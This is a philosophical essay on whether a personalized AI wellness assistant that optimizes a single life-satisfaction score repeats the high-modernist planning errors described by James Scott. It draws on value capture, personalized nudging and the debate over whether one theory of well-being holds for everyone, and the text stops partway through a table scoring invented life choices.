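# Personalized means and a single end in optimizing for well-being

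## Background: what a personalized system can vary and what it can leave fixed

Personalizing a system that advises people on how to live means adapting what it does to facts about the individual user. This can change something minor, such as when a message arrives, or something as fundamental as the standard for judging whether that user's life has improved.

In an invented example, a company sells a wellness assistant, a program that talks with its users and suggests changes to their days. Amara, a nurse on night shifts, gets short messages with sleep advice at the end of each shift. Tomas, a widower who has stopped seeing his friends, gets a gentle suggestion that he join a walking group. Wen is writing a doctoral thesis that makes her miserable and that she regards as the most important thing she will ever do. The assistant tells her bluntly, as she prefers, to cut her hours and think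 about whether to finish. Once a month it asks all three how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the company's engineers adjust the program to raise their answers. The advice and its delivery differ for each person, but the company measures success the same way for all three.

### High modernism, legibility and metis

The worry about such a system draws on the work of James C. Scott, a political scientist who studied why so many large plans for improving human life failed. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott uses the term "high modernism" for the confidence that experts can redesign social life from above by a rational plan. He distinguishes it from science, describing it as a faith that borrowed its authority from the real successes of nineteenth-century engineering and medicine.

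High modernism depends on legibility, the simplification of people and places into categories that an administrator can record and act on, because a planner cannot redesign what he has no record of. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, Scott gives the example of a small road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, because each name tells the locals where the road goes. State maps call it Route 77. That name doesn't indicate where the road goes, but an ambulance driver can use it to find the road, which Scott acknowledges is a significant gain.

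The categories often leave out metis, Scott's word for practical, local knowledge that comes from experience and is hard to write down as rules. In a Malaysian village where he did fieldwork, an old man named Mat Isa saved a mango tree from red ants by luring colonies of black ants into dried palm fronds and setting the fronds against the trunk. Scott doubts that any agricultural official in the district knew even the basics about ants. He also doubts that Mat Isa would have bothered with the fronds if the local shop had sold a cheap pesticide, so he is not being nostalgic when he defends metis.

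German forestry illustrates these ideas. Late in the eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony began to measure forests only by their yearly timber revenue, and foresters replanted them to increase it, using one species, all of one age, in straight rows. Yields held up for nearly a century. Then the soil built up by the old forests became depleted, disease and storms did more damage, and growth fell steeply.

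Scott blames the great human catastrophes on a combination of simplification, confidence, an authoritarian state, and a population too weak to resist it. He writes that large companies simplify as governments do, but that for companies the simplification has to be profitable.

In *High Modernism made our world*, on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Henry Farrell likens the planners of the 1960s to Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who trust algorithms and "objective functions" to make the world more efficient and harmonious. But he allows that a large language model, the kind of program that would run the wellness assistant, does not work by fixed rules as the old bureaucracies did, even though it simplifies the text it learns from. He treats it as an open question whether machine learning can capture some of the tacit knowledge that Scott prized. That possibility is why personalization looks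 like a remedy. An assistant that has talked with Amara after two hundred night shifts may have information about her days that no standard form would record.

### Three accounts of what makes a life go well

The company's satisfaction scale reflects one of several rival theories of well-being. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains, philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, and a theory of well-being is an account of what that is. Money does not qualify, because it is worth having only for what it brings. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) uses wealth as its example of a merely instrumental good.

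Such theories usually fall into three families, a division that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit:

- Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Crisp (2016), in *Theories of Well-being*, separates this claim about what is good for people from the psychological claim that people always pursue their own pleasure, which a hedonist can reject.
- Desire-satisfaction theories hold that the best life for a person is the one that best fulfils her desires over its whole length.
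- Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

The division is a convention, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive classification, but it is enough to show why the choice of theory matters for Wen. A hedonist would count her miserable days against the thesis and might well tell her to stop. A desire theorist would ask what she most wants across her whole life, which could be to finish the thesis even if it makes her miserable. An objective-list theorist who puts achievement on the list could count the thesis as good for her even in a month when she has stopped wanting it. Her answer on the 0-to-10 scale matches none of the three theories exactly, but it is probably closest to a desire theory, since people asked about their lives as a whole tend to compare what they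 have with what they wanted.

### How a score becomes advice

Training is how the monthly answers shape what the assistant tells people. The assistant is a program containing a very large collection of adjustable numbers, which together determine its reply to any message. During training, the program produces a reply, the reply receives a score, and an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly to make high-scoring replies more likely. Engineers run this loop a vast number of times. The objective is the score that the loop raises, so whoever picks the objective decides what counts as success.

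Some objectives, such as hours slept, are easy to write down. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a kind or helpful reply, so developers often collect human judgements instead. People read pairs of replies and mark the better one, and the developers fit a second program, called a reward model, to predict those marks. The reward model assigns a number to any reply, including replies no person has judged, and that number is the objective for training the first program. The wellness company could build a reward model from its past users' monthly answers. It would take in a conversation and estimate how much the user's satisfaction is likely to rise afterwards.

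One reward model can produce very different advice for different people. The model scores a reply together with whatever the conversation reveals about the user, so a suggestion to go to bed at nine in the morning can score high for Amara and low for Tomas. A program trained against this model will learn to treat them differently because doing so earns the highest score. What Amara later tells the assistant about her ward or her children changes the program's input, and therefore its advice, but not its objective.

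### Stuart Mills on delivery and choice

Research on nudges offers a vocabulary for this kind of tailoring. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, such as by making one option the default, to steer people without taking any option away. Nudges that treat everyone alike can backfire. In *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal*, an essay for Behavioral Scientist, the behavioural economist Stuart Mills describes how Linda Thunström and her colleagues gave the same nudge to spendthrifts and tightwads. Both groups spent less, which helped the spendthrifts but moved the tightwads, who already spent too little, further from the optimum.

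Mills (2020) responded in *Personalized nudging* with a two-part framework. Delivery personalization varies how a person is nudged. If Sasha procrastinates and Rory cares about other people's opinions, a default may work on Sasha, while a message about what most people do may work better on Rory, though both nudges serve a similar goal. Choice personalization varies what the person is nudged towards. John and Susan both want to save for retirement, but contributing 6 percent of pay is too much for John and too little for Susan, so the pension plan steers him to 4 percent and her to 8 percent.

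Some researchers have argued that choice personalization is not nudging because it interferes with freedom of choice. Mills replies in his doctoral thesis that a planner can change which option a person sees first while leaving every other option open. That seems right, and it means a planner can do both kinds of tailoring at once.

Choice personalization is the deeper of the two, but it does not by itself give John and Susan separate standards. Mills (2020), in *A Theory of Personalised Nudging*, describes such a pair of savers. One gets a higher rate because she frequently under-saves, and the other gets a lower rate because he frequently over-saves. "Under-saves" and "over-saves" both presuppose a correct amount of saving, and somebody has to say what makes it correct.

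Suppose a pension provider's rule is that everyone should retire on two-thirds of their working income. John has a good pension from an earlier job and can reach the target by paying in 4 percent. Susan started late and needs to pay in 8 percent. The provider gives them different rates by applying the same rule. Now suppose John would rather spend the money on his children while they are young and live on less at seventy. If he drops to 2 percent, he counts as an under-saver under the rule. More data about his salary and his old pension would make the estimate of his rate more accurate, but it wouldn't change the two-thirds target.

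Experiments on tailored nudges can have the same structure. *Just in time but a bit delayed* reports a trial in which 200 healthy people shopped on a mock supermarket app. The researchers varied whether they personalized the type of nudge, its content, both or neither, but they judged every basket by how healthy it was, even if the shopper would have preferred less healthy food. Shoppers accepted more of the nudges when the type was personalized. The researchers also asked shoppers how satisfied they were with their food choices. The nudged groups, personalized or not, chose healthier baskets and were more satisfied than the control group.

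Mills acknowledges that counting how many people follow a nudge is fairly easy, but objectively establishing the best outcome for a person is much harder. He points to a revision by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the economist and the legal scholar who made nudging famous. In 2003 they called a policy paternalistic if it aimed to make people better off. In 2008 they added the words "as judged by themselves", which Mills reads as building a tendency towards personalization into the theory of nudging. But the phrase is ambiguous, since a planner could follow it by asking everyone the same satisfaction question and trusting the answers, or by letting each person decide which question to answer.

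### Five levels of personalization

A system can vary five things from person to person, and Mills's two components cover the first two. The table lists all five and shows where the wellness assistant falls on each.

| Level | What can differ between users | The wellness assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Timing, wording, tone, type of nudge | Differs: short messages for Amara, blunt ones for Wen |
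| Action | What the system recommends | Differs: sleep, company, fewer hours of work |
| Weights on goods | How much each good, such as pleasure or achievement, counts in the score | The company sets no weights; each user does her own weighing when she answers |
| Theory of well-being | What the score is meant to track | The same for everyone: satisfaction with life |
| Who chooses the theory | The developer, the user, or someone else | The company chooses for everyone |

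A system personalizes means if it varies only delivery and action, so that it acts differently with different people but keeps the same standard of success for all of them. It personalizes ends if the standard itself differs between people. The theory of well-being clearly belongs with ends, but the weights are harder to place. If a company scores every user on the same list of goods but counts achievement double for Wen, one could say that she has her own end, or that she has the common end with a different setting.

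The satisfaction scale makes the matter harder still, because users weigh the parts of their lives in their heads and report only a number. If Wen answers 8 in the middle of her worst month because her thesis is going well, her answer gives the thesis as much weight as she thinks it deserves. This is a real merit of the company's measure, and any criticism of the assistant has to address it. But if she sincerely answers 3, the company cannot accept that her life is still going well because the work is good, since it applies a theory of well-being that excludes this possibility and that she did not choose.

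The last two levels can also vary independently. The company might infer from Wen's messages that she is the achieving type and start scoring her by pages written. Her theory would then differ from Tomas's, although neither of them chose it. Or Tomas might read some philosophy and settle on life satisfaction for himself. His score would stay the same, but he would now have authority over it.

A system can finely tailor its delivery and actions to each user while taking its objective for all of them from one theory of well-being, chosen by someone else. Does such a system escape the central error of high-modernist planning, or does the error survive in the shared objective and in the training that optimizes for it? A critic could object that the Prussian foresters planted every plot alike and that they counted only timber. A forester who chose the species and spacing to suit each plot but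 still counted only timber would have met only the first objection.

The two sides dispute whether a single theory of well-being resembles that account book. Timber revenue was a partial measure of a forest, whereas a theory of well-being is meant to cover everything that matters to how a life goes. Invariabilism is the view that the same theory is true of every being that can fare well or badly. If it is correct, holding the theory constant might be no more objectionable than using the same thermometer on every patient. A theory might also be general enough to let what is good for each person depend on that person. Under a desire theory, for example, the system would find out what Wen wants and help her get it.

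## Which parts of the high-modernist error personalization removes

Scott gives two explanations in *Seeing Like a State*, and they bear differently on a personalized system. The first explains how planners could do so much damage. Scott insists that a full disaster requires four conditions: administrators have simplified a society enough to engineer it on a large scale, high-modernist ideology makes them want to, an authoritarian state is willing to use force to carry out the plan, and war, revolution or economic collapse has left the population unable to resist. Simplification alone is an ordinary tool of government, as necessary for providing welfare as for rounding up minorities. Where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens, their ideology could lead to reform.

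The other explanation is about why the plans failed once a state imposed them. Every plan leaves out things that a working society depends on. Workers can nearly stop a factory by following its rules to the letter, because production relies on improvisations that nobody wrote down. Scott cites a study of two East German factories before 1989, both short of spare parts and under pressure to meet quotas. Each depended on two employees of modest rank whose jobs did not appear in the official table of organization. One kept the old machines running with improvised repairs, and the other drove across the country bartering goods such as soap powder, cosmetics and good wine for parts.

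By the first explanation, the wellness company is largely in the clear. It has no police, and Amara, Tomas and Wen can all delete the program. But a plan can leave out something essential even if nobody forces it on anyone, so the company can't rest its case there. Scott doesn't divide the high-modernist error into parts, but his two explanations contain at least four faults that a planner could commit separately:

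- Uniform treatment: the planner gives everyone the same thing.
- Neglect of local knowledge: the planner ignores what people on the spot know about how things work.
- One imposed end: the planner decides for everyone what counts as success.
- Unchecked power: the people affected cannot stop the plan or change it.

Suppose a father knows each of his children well and treats each one differently, but steers them all towards law school. He commits the third fault but not the first two, and whether he also commits the fourth depends on how old the children are. A personalized optimizer, a system that adjusts what it does for each person to raise a score, might resemble him.

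### Plans that failed by their own standards

The best case for a personalized optimizer starts from the fact that many of Scott's planners failed to achieve their own goals. Scott writes that even for purposes as narrow as timber or factory output, a one-dimensional map of an activity "will simply not do", because production depends on processes the map omits. The Soviet collective farm fell short of its planners' expectations, and by treating farmers like factory hands it destroyed many of their skills.

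If this is the core of the error, the planners lacked information, and their goals could have been perfectly good. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, writes that economists will see Scott's book as the final stage in the Austrian school's struggle against central planning. Friedrich Hayek, who belonged to that school, likewise objected that nobody at the centre can gather the scattered knowledge that people use in running their own affairs. Scott shares Hayek's doubts about planning, but he rejects the conclusion that markets should be left to coordinate everything, since he thinks large-scale capitalism standardizes people too.

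Personalization also answers the complaint that planners treat people uniformly. Planners as different as the architect Le Corbusier and Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, designed for what Scott calls "standardized citizens", who needed a set number of square feet of housing and litres of water and had no tastes, history or opinions. Scott thinks they did this deliberately, because treating people as interchangeable units gives a planner's questions definite numerical answers.

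Machine learning loosens this constraint. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, compare the crude, broad categories of nineteenth-century bureaucracies with those algorithms produce. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", moves them between these groups as they watch, and could in principle create a new category for one viewer's odd habits. Such methods discard much less information than a bureaucracy, and they capture some tacit knowledge, as when a program imitates a musician's style.

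One kind of uniformity remains, because a point gained by Tomas counts as much in the company's results as a point gained by Wen. This is arguably a virtue. The planners used standard units partly because they wanted everybody to have the basics.

The wellness assistant would even follow some of Scott's advice to planners. He tells them to take small steps and watch what happens, to prefer changes they can undo, and to leave room for surprises. An assistant that sends Tomas one suggestion, sees how he responds and tries another the next week is doing roughly that. Scott's last rule is to assume that people who join a project later will have the insight to improve its design. The assistant does less well on this one, because Tomas can improve its picture of him but not the measure the company uses to judge his progress.

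### What the score lets in

A critic can accept all of this and still object to the kind of knowledge the system acquires. Training rewards nothing but the score, so information about a user affects the advice only if it helps predict how an action will change that score.

Suppose Tomas tells the assistant that he is staying at home because he thinks a husband owes his wife a year of mourning. The assistant can use this to predict that he will ignore an invitation to a walking group this month, so it might wait until spring, or describe the walk as something his wife would have wanted. But Tomas was saying what he thinks is worth doing with this year, not how receptive he is. A friend who heard him might decide that getting him out of the house was the wrong aim, while the assistant cannot revise its aim in that way.

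The strength of this objection depends on what the score measures. If the company counted social outings, the objection would be very hard to answer. The satisfaction question leaves more of the judgment to Tomas, because he decides what matters when he answers. If he answered 7 in the middle of his grief, the assistant would learn to let him grieve, so the score does reflect his view of what is worth wanting, though only as a single number.

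Scott notes in a footnote that social scientists typically measure something as diffuse as a community's well-being by asking people to rate it on a scale set in advance. A rating of 7 does not show whether Tomas is at peace with his grief or has just had a pleasant month. The system could look for the difference in his messages, but it would use whatever it found to predict his next rating.

Such a system may also understand its data poorly. Janeway (2023), replying to Farrell and Fourcade in *High-Tech Modernism*, argues that as a dataset grows, its correlations multiply so fast that real causes become harder to pick out. He thinks meaning is even harder to identify, because it depends on the context in which people produced and used the data. Tomas's quiet evenings could be a sign of grief or contentment. A conversational assistant has an advantage over the sentencing and search algorithms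 Janeway discusses, because it can ask Tomas which it is.

Even a system that modeled its users perfectly might leave them with less knowledge of their own. Scott argues that high-modernist schemes wore down the skill and initiative of the people they were meant to help, until those people needed the close supervision that planners had assumed they needed from the start. He proposes judging any planned form of social life by how far it promises to increase the skills, knowledge and responsibility of the people in it.

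The assistant could fail this test by doing its job well. If it tells Amara when to sleep after every shift, she may never learn to judge her own tiredness, and her monthly answers might not reveal the loss while the program keeps running. An assistant that taught her to judge for herself would pass, but the company's training would not favour it if both versions produced the same answers. However, Scott's evidence comes from collective farms, factories and planned cities, and whether the effect carries over to software is an empirical question.

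### Whose wishes the results express

Farrell and Fourcade call the use of machine learning to organize social, economic and political life "high-tech modernism." They think it shares high modernism's impulse to control but changes how people can respond to being classified. Drawing on the philosopher Ian Hacking, they point out that someone who knows how an institution has classified her can come to fit the category or contest it, and officials may then revise it. Machine classification replaces this visible loop with a closed one, in which the system assigns people to categories without their knowledge, records how they respond, and reclassifies them.

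American lending illustrates the change. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by characteristics such as gender and race, or refused credit to poor and mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. The prejudice was visible on a map. Once the law forbade discrimination by category, lenders turned to individual scores, and later to machine learning that can use signals as weak as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Farrell and Fourcade argue that racial disparities persisted but became harder to see and to fight collectively.

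The wellness assistant could have the same effect. Suppose it finds that helping night-shift nurses accept their rota makes them more satisfied, and sooner, than encouraging them to complain about it. Each nurse would get tactful advice in the style she prefers. Amara sees only her own messages, so she could not tell that the assistant was steering the whole ward away from a complaint.

Someone also has to decide what the loop maximizes. Farrell and Fourcade say that platform companies choose objectives that suit their business priorities. Social media firms maximize engagement, while Amazon cares more about purchases. But the user sees results that reflect her own past choices and those of people like her. This is the basis of Farrell and Fourcade's central claim that high-tech modernism passes off heavily mediated outcomes as "the unmediated expression of people's own true wishes".

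The claim applies especially to a satisfaction score. Imagine that after a year of conversations with the assistant, Wen leaves her doctorate and answers 8. The company can cite her answer as proof that it gave her what she wanted, but the assistant's advice helped form the preferences behind that answer, and the company had trained the assistant to produce high answers. She would also answer 8 if good advice had helped her see that the thesis was a mistake, so the score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Farrell and Fourcade's essay is an interpretation based on examples and doesn't estimate how often people mistake a mediated result for their own wish.

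Personalization does least to curb unchecked power. In the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, Scott names three barriers to planners in liberal societies. One is the belief in a private sphere where the state may not interfere. Another is the liberal economic idea that an economy is too complex for officials to manage in detail. The third and most important is working representative institutions, through which people can make their objections felt.

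The company gets past the first barrier because Tomas chooses to tell the assistant about his marriage. It would get past the second if its data were good enough. Personalization does not supply the third. Users can leave, which is a real check that Scott's villagers often lacked, but leaving does not give them a say in the objective. Leaving is harder still for the gig workers Janeway wants to include, because their income depends on a platform whose algorithms allocate the work.

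Janeway is more hopeful about resistance than Farrell and Fourcade. He points to the revival of antitrust law and regulators' interest in gig work, and wonders whether these are the start of a "double movement", Karl Polanyi's term for a society's protective reaction against the spread of markets, though he suggests this may be wishful thinking. He also notes that Farrell and Fourcade seem to have the capitalist West in mind and that Chinese or Russian versions would look different. If an authoritarian state ran the wellness assistant, Scott's four conditions could all hold, however well the program tailored its advice.

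### Values off the rack

The remaining fault is the single imposed end. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) argues that a shared measure can harm even people who accept it willingly. He describes a couple on a European holiday who skipped operas and cancelled dinners with a friend because neither added to their Fitbit step counts. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

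By his definition, value capture begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present them with an explicit version of some value, usually simplified or numerical. That version comes to dominate their practical reasoning in that part of life without their having adapted it. This counts as value capture whether or not they consent to it. But a person who uses a number as a proxy isn't captured, so long as she occasionally checks whether it still serves what she cares about and drops it if it doesn't. An academic can be captured while sincerely saying that he values wisdom, if in practice he judges every article by its citations.

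Nguyen thinks people need to tailor their values because they find out which ones suit them by trying them. He relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people try out specific goals and notice how life goes under them, taking boredom as a bad sign and absorption as a good one, rather than deriving those goals from an abstract idea of the good. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first aimed to move up the standard difficulty scale, as most beginners do, and it made him miserable. He flourished after he began to look for elegant climbs and do them with as much control as he could, an adjustment that somebody who takes her values "off the rack" never makes.

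Institutional measures fit individuals badly because institutions need numbers that mean the same thing to people who share little background. In an example Nguyen takes from the historian Theodore Porter, the hide, an old English measure of land, was enough to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground. Only people who knew the place could say how large a hide was there. A distant official can administer acres easily, but he can't tell from the acreage whether a family could live on the land. Even a well-meaning institution, such as a charity, would lose this information.

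### A metric made for one person

It isn't clear whether Nguyen would accept a measure that a system fitted to Wen alone. Adjusting the target is clearly not enough, since separate step targets, like John's and Susan's different savings rates, would still serve one standard. A deeper calibration might give finished chapters more weight than cheerful evenings in Wen's score.

Nguyen argues that values can fit badly either because they come from outside or because they have to work at a large scale. He isolates the problem of scale with a slightly fictionalized story about a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The participants settled on two targets, 5 percent more faculty posts and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to push for creative work, but nobody could have tracked it over the years as the faculty representatives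 changed. So even though the participants chose the targets themselves, the targets left out something he valued. Wen's private measure would largely avoid the problem of scale because nobody else would have to share it, but it would still come from outside.

How much that matters depends on why people should take part in shaping their values. Nguyen's argument is instrumental. He says people know their own circumstances better than a distant institution can, so the values they help shape fit them better. Personalization threatens that premise. If the assistant knew Wen's circumstances better than she did, and revised her measure as her life went on, this argument would give her little reason to object. Nguyen also mentions the argument that taking part in forming one's values is good in itself, but he says he is undecided about it and does not rely on it. Anyone who wants to reject even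 a perfectly fitted measure will probably need that second argument.

The instrumental argument also requires a way to tell whether one set of values fits better than another. Nguyen appeals to flourishing and well-being or, for readers who distrust those words, to a more emotionally positive life. So people's goals vary, but the test for them is the same. Someone who defends a single theory of well-being could accept Nguyen's whole account of climbing and conclude that the assistant should help each user find the goals under which she flourishes, where flourishing is the same for everyone. On this reading, Nguyen objects to standardizing people's specific goals but not to using a single theory of well-being.

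His distinction between using a proxy and being captured by one is more awkward for the company. Wen can decide that her monthly number no longer tracks anything she cares about. A program in training has no richer standard to check its objective against. Only the engineers can replace the measure, and they know much less about Wen's life than she does.

### The case for common metrics

Some goals need one measure for everybody. Nguyen's examples are cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates. A precise, shared target lets very large numbers of people act together on these goals, and may well be worth having even if it fits individuals less well. He finds it much harder to see what people would gain by sharing one specification of value in fitness, music or family life. In the abstract of an earlier draft, he calls this position "value federalism", by analogy with setting some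 laws nationally and others locally.

Scott largely agrees. He calls a single metric "an invaluable tool" for people who understand which questions it cannot answer, and says that problems arise only when it becomes "hegemonic". But a measure can become hegemonic against its makers' wishes. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's findings on the Human Development Index, the United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published it with a long report, in which they called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

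High modernism provides evidence that people have ends in common. In *Authoritarian High Modernism*, Scott concedes that his account is in one respect "grossly unfair", because doctors and public-health engineers who could have saved millions of lives often had to overcome prejudice and entrenched interests. People with very different ideas of a good life benefited from not dying young.

A common measure can also protect the people it covers. If every user of the wellness assistant were measured on her own scale, it would be hard to tell whether the program served nurses worse than widowers. Farrell and Fourcade worry that personalized categories make it harder for people to recognize a common fate, and personalized standards of success could make it harder still. Personalizing ends might therefore reduce the third fault but worsen the fourth.

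Still, by Nguyen's reasoning, the company needs a good argument for scoring everyone's well-being the same way. Two countries have to agree on what counts as a tonne of carbon, but Wen and Tomas can each have a good life without agreeing on what makes a life go well.

### If the error is about knowledge, and if it is about ends

Scott's text supports both diagnoses. He argues that plans failed mostly because planners left out what local people knew. But he also accuses the states that threaten human well-being of disregarding their subjects' "values, desires, and objections", which better information alone would not have fixed.

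If the core error was ignorance, personalization corrects much of it. The company would still have to find out, for example, where the system mistakes a correlation for a cause and whether users lose skills. Even some defects in the objective would be gaps in knowledge. A narrow plan depends on processes outside it, so a company that cared only about satisfaction would still have to learn what sustains satisfaction over decades, which might include mourning and difficult work that lower it for a while. The company could keep the shared objective if it measured satisfaction over a long enough period.

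If the core error is about ends, more data about each user won't correct it, because the objective determines which data matter. Scott thinks high-modernist planning assumed a "truly heroic" certainty about what human welfare means. Any remedy would have to change the weights, the theory of welfare or who chooses that theory. Farrell complains on Programmable Mutter that Scott offered no general alternative as strong as his critique, but two of Scott's examples suggest a useful direction.

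One is a nutrition circular from Yale's health clinic. It recommended as varied a diet as possible because researchers had discovered many essential nutrients in the previous two decades and would presumably find more. A company that thought the same way about the goods in a life would protect parts of Wen's life that its score doesn't measure. The other is the Vietnam Memorial in Washington, a wall of names to which visitors bring poems, shoes and hands of cards. Scott admires it because it leaves visitors to complete its meaning. A system modeled on it would let Wen decide what her year was for and then help her with it.

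Both remedies assume that setting one end for everybody is a mistake. Scott's history cannot establish that, because the other ends he describes, such as factory output and efficient traffic, were as partial as the foresters' goal of producing timber.

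## Whether one theory of well-being can be right for everyone

A planner who sets one end for everybody may pick one that is too narrow, as timber revenue was for a forest. A more serious possibility is that no single end, however broad, suits everybody. Philosophers have mostly debated this without planners in mind, asking whether the same things make life good for a newborn, a dog and an adult human.

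### Invariabilism and what it leaves open

In *Welfare Invariabilism*, Lin (2018) defends invariabilism, the view that one theory of well-being holds for every subject that can fare well or badly. Variabilists deny this. Frugé discusses a more exact version of invariabilism in *Structuring Wellbeing*. On this version, all subjects share one list of basic goods and bads and one way of calculating how much each item adds to a life. Basic goods are good for someone in themselves, not because of what they lead to.

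The part about calculation helps to classify the weights on goods, which could otherwise have belonged with either means or ends. If achievement counts double for Wen and nothing further explains why, invariabilism is false. But invariabilism can still be true if achievement counts double because she cares about it twice as much as most people do, and caring has this effect for everyone.

The view that one theory of well-being is right for everyone is compatible with people living differently, since they get pleasure or friendship from different things. It is also compatible with some subjects being unable to obtain every good. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, a post by the research group Rethink Priorities, gives the example of theoretical contemplation, which could belong on the one true list of goods even though no fish is likely to engage in it.

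Fletcher (2009), in *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, criticizes a different claim under the same name, that whatever enhances well-being in one context must enhance it in every other. He imagines two people who have led identical lives, solitary and full of pain. Shortly before they die, someone leaves a note in one person's cell that reads "Gorillas cannot swim". If knowledge always makes a life better, the person who reads it is slightly better off than the other, which Fletcher finds implausible.

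One could answer that only knowledge of important truths is good for people. Fletcher replies that this confuses a good with the conditions under which it is good, and that even knowing the proof of Fermat's last theorem might not benefit someone who is destitute. He illustrates his alternative with a deliberately simple example, in which only pleasure can make a life better, and it fails to do so when it is malicious, base or founded on a false belief. But that rule could hold for everyone, so one can accept both Fletcher's argument and Lin's conclusion.

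*Well-being is dead, long live well-being!* makes the more radical argument that the standards of well-being depend on the context in which someone makes a claim about it. On this view, judgments about well-being can still be objective once the context is clear.

### Lin's argument and the main objection to it

The variety of living things seems at first to favour variabilism. The philosopher Richard Kraut observes that unimpeded flying is good for birds, and that what is good for an animal depends on what kind of animal it is. Lin agrees that it is natural to draw the variabilist conclusion, but he argues that the variety of subjects does not support it. As Frugé reports, he gives two reasons for accepting invariabilism instead:

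1. Other things being equal, a simpler and more unified theory is preferable, and one theory for all subjects is simpler than several.
2. If different theories were true of different subjects, something should explain why. Lin examines several candidate explanations and rejects them.

The Rethink Priorities post illustrates the second reason with the birds again. Suppose that flying is a basic good for birds but not for fish. Repeating that flying is good for birds would not explain the difference. If the explanation is that birds need to fly to find food, mate and escape predators, then flying is good only because of what it leads to, so it isn't a basic good. Fish also benefit from moving freely, and both kinds of animal presumably move to satisfy desires, seek pleasures and avoid pains, so the explanation ends up relying on goods that birds and fish share.

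If Lin is right, many existing theories are false, because they don't fit the simplest subjects. He makes a related argument in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*. He calls a theory sophisticated if it implies that nothing can be basically good for a subject who lacks fairly complex mental capacities, such as the ability to believe that something is good. Dogs and newborns can fare well without those capacities, so no sophisticated theory is true of them. A defender might say a sophisticated theory is true only of adults.

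Lin then imagines a newborn, Baby, who has a great deal of pleasure and very little pain. On the defender's view, a simple theory such as hedonism is true of Baby until he can value things in the sophisticated way, and the sophisticated theory applies from then on. Suppose Baby gains this ability but doesn't use it for a while, and his pleasures and pains don't change. His well-being would drop from very high to zero or below merely because he gained the ability. Lin thinks this is absurd and concludes that sophisticated theories are false of adults too.

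This argument counts against the view that the wellness company's satisfaction scale records well-being itself. If well-being were the judgment that one's life as a whole is going well, a newborn couldn't have any. The company could still use people's answers as evidence of something else, such as how much pleasure they have.

The main objection to Lin's case for invariabilism is that differences between subjects may have a good explanation. His second reason works by elimination, so a single successful explanation would defeat it. Frugé proposes that things become good for a subject because the subject values them. A cat can value having its hunger satisfied but cannot value free jazz, as the saxophonist Ornette Coleman did. In *Human and Animal Well-Being*, Bruckner (2021) holds that humans benefit from satisfying desires for which they can offer reasons, and he develops a separate desire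 theory for animals.

Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either. The philosopher Ben Bradley appeals to it in arguing that there is only one basic good. Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, holds that there are several, so he accepts some complexity within a theory when he thinks the facts require it. A variabilist can defend complexity between subjects on the same grounds.

But separate theories have a drawback too, because they make it harder to compare different people's well-being. Tomlin, in *Saplings or Caterpillars*, argues that children are worse off than adults if the same standards apply to both. Someone who finds that hard to believe might want a separate standard for childhood. It would then be harder to say whether a father's sacrifice for his daughter harms him more than it benefits her.

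Showing that variabilism is true would also not be enough to support the critic of planning. Even if different theories were true of dogs and adult humans, one theory might still be true of all adults. Anyone who objects to a single end for Tomas and Wen needs a reason to think that what is ultimately good differs from one adult to another.

### Listing goods and explaining them

Whether a shared theory of well-being lets people have different ends depends on how it explains why things are good for them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* credits Roger Crisp with distinguishing enumerative theories, which only name the things that make a person's life go better, from explanatory theories, which identify what makes those things good for her.

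Later papers by Guy Fletcher and Christopher Woodard develop the distinction. Frugé reports that Woodard separates the question of what someone's welfare consists of from the question of what makes something part of it. Fletcher's example of an answer to the second question is that something is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it.

Lin argues that hedonism, objective-list theories and desire theories all list goods and explain why they are good, although the first two can seem only to list and the third only to explain. A desire theorist lists one kind of good, satisfied desire. A hedonist who says that a particular sensation is good because it is pleasant has explained why it is good, even if he has no further account of why pleasure is good.

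Lin's correction seems right, but theories still differ in how far the explanation depends on the person. If knowledge is on an objective list, a piece of knowledge is good for someone because it is knowledge, whoever she is and whatever she cares about. On a desire theory, it is good for her because she wants it. A desire theory is like a restaurant rule that each guest gets the dish she ordered. The rule applies to every guest, but what she gets depends on her order. An objective list theory is like a rule that every guest gets equal portions of the chef's four favourite dishes, which makes every plate the same.

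A desire theory can be true of everyone and still make very different things good for different people, which is the central reply to the claim that a single theory imposes a single end. A single list of goods with fixed weights allows less of this variation.

### A monk, a runner and a father

Three invented people each face a choice. A monk in a silent order could leave and teach in a school. A runner could train for four more years to try to reach the Olympics, or stop and take a pleasant job as a coach. A father who gave up chemistry to bring up three small children could hire a nanny and return to the laboratory.

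The table scores each option from 0 to 10 on each of four goods that could appear on an objective list, then adds the scores with equal weights.

| Option | Pleasure | Love and friendship | Knowledge | Achievement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk stays in the order | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| Monk leaves to teach | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 24 |
| Runner keeps training | 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| Runner becomes a coach | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 18 |
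| Father stays at home | 4 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
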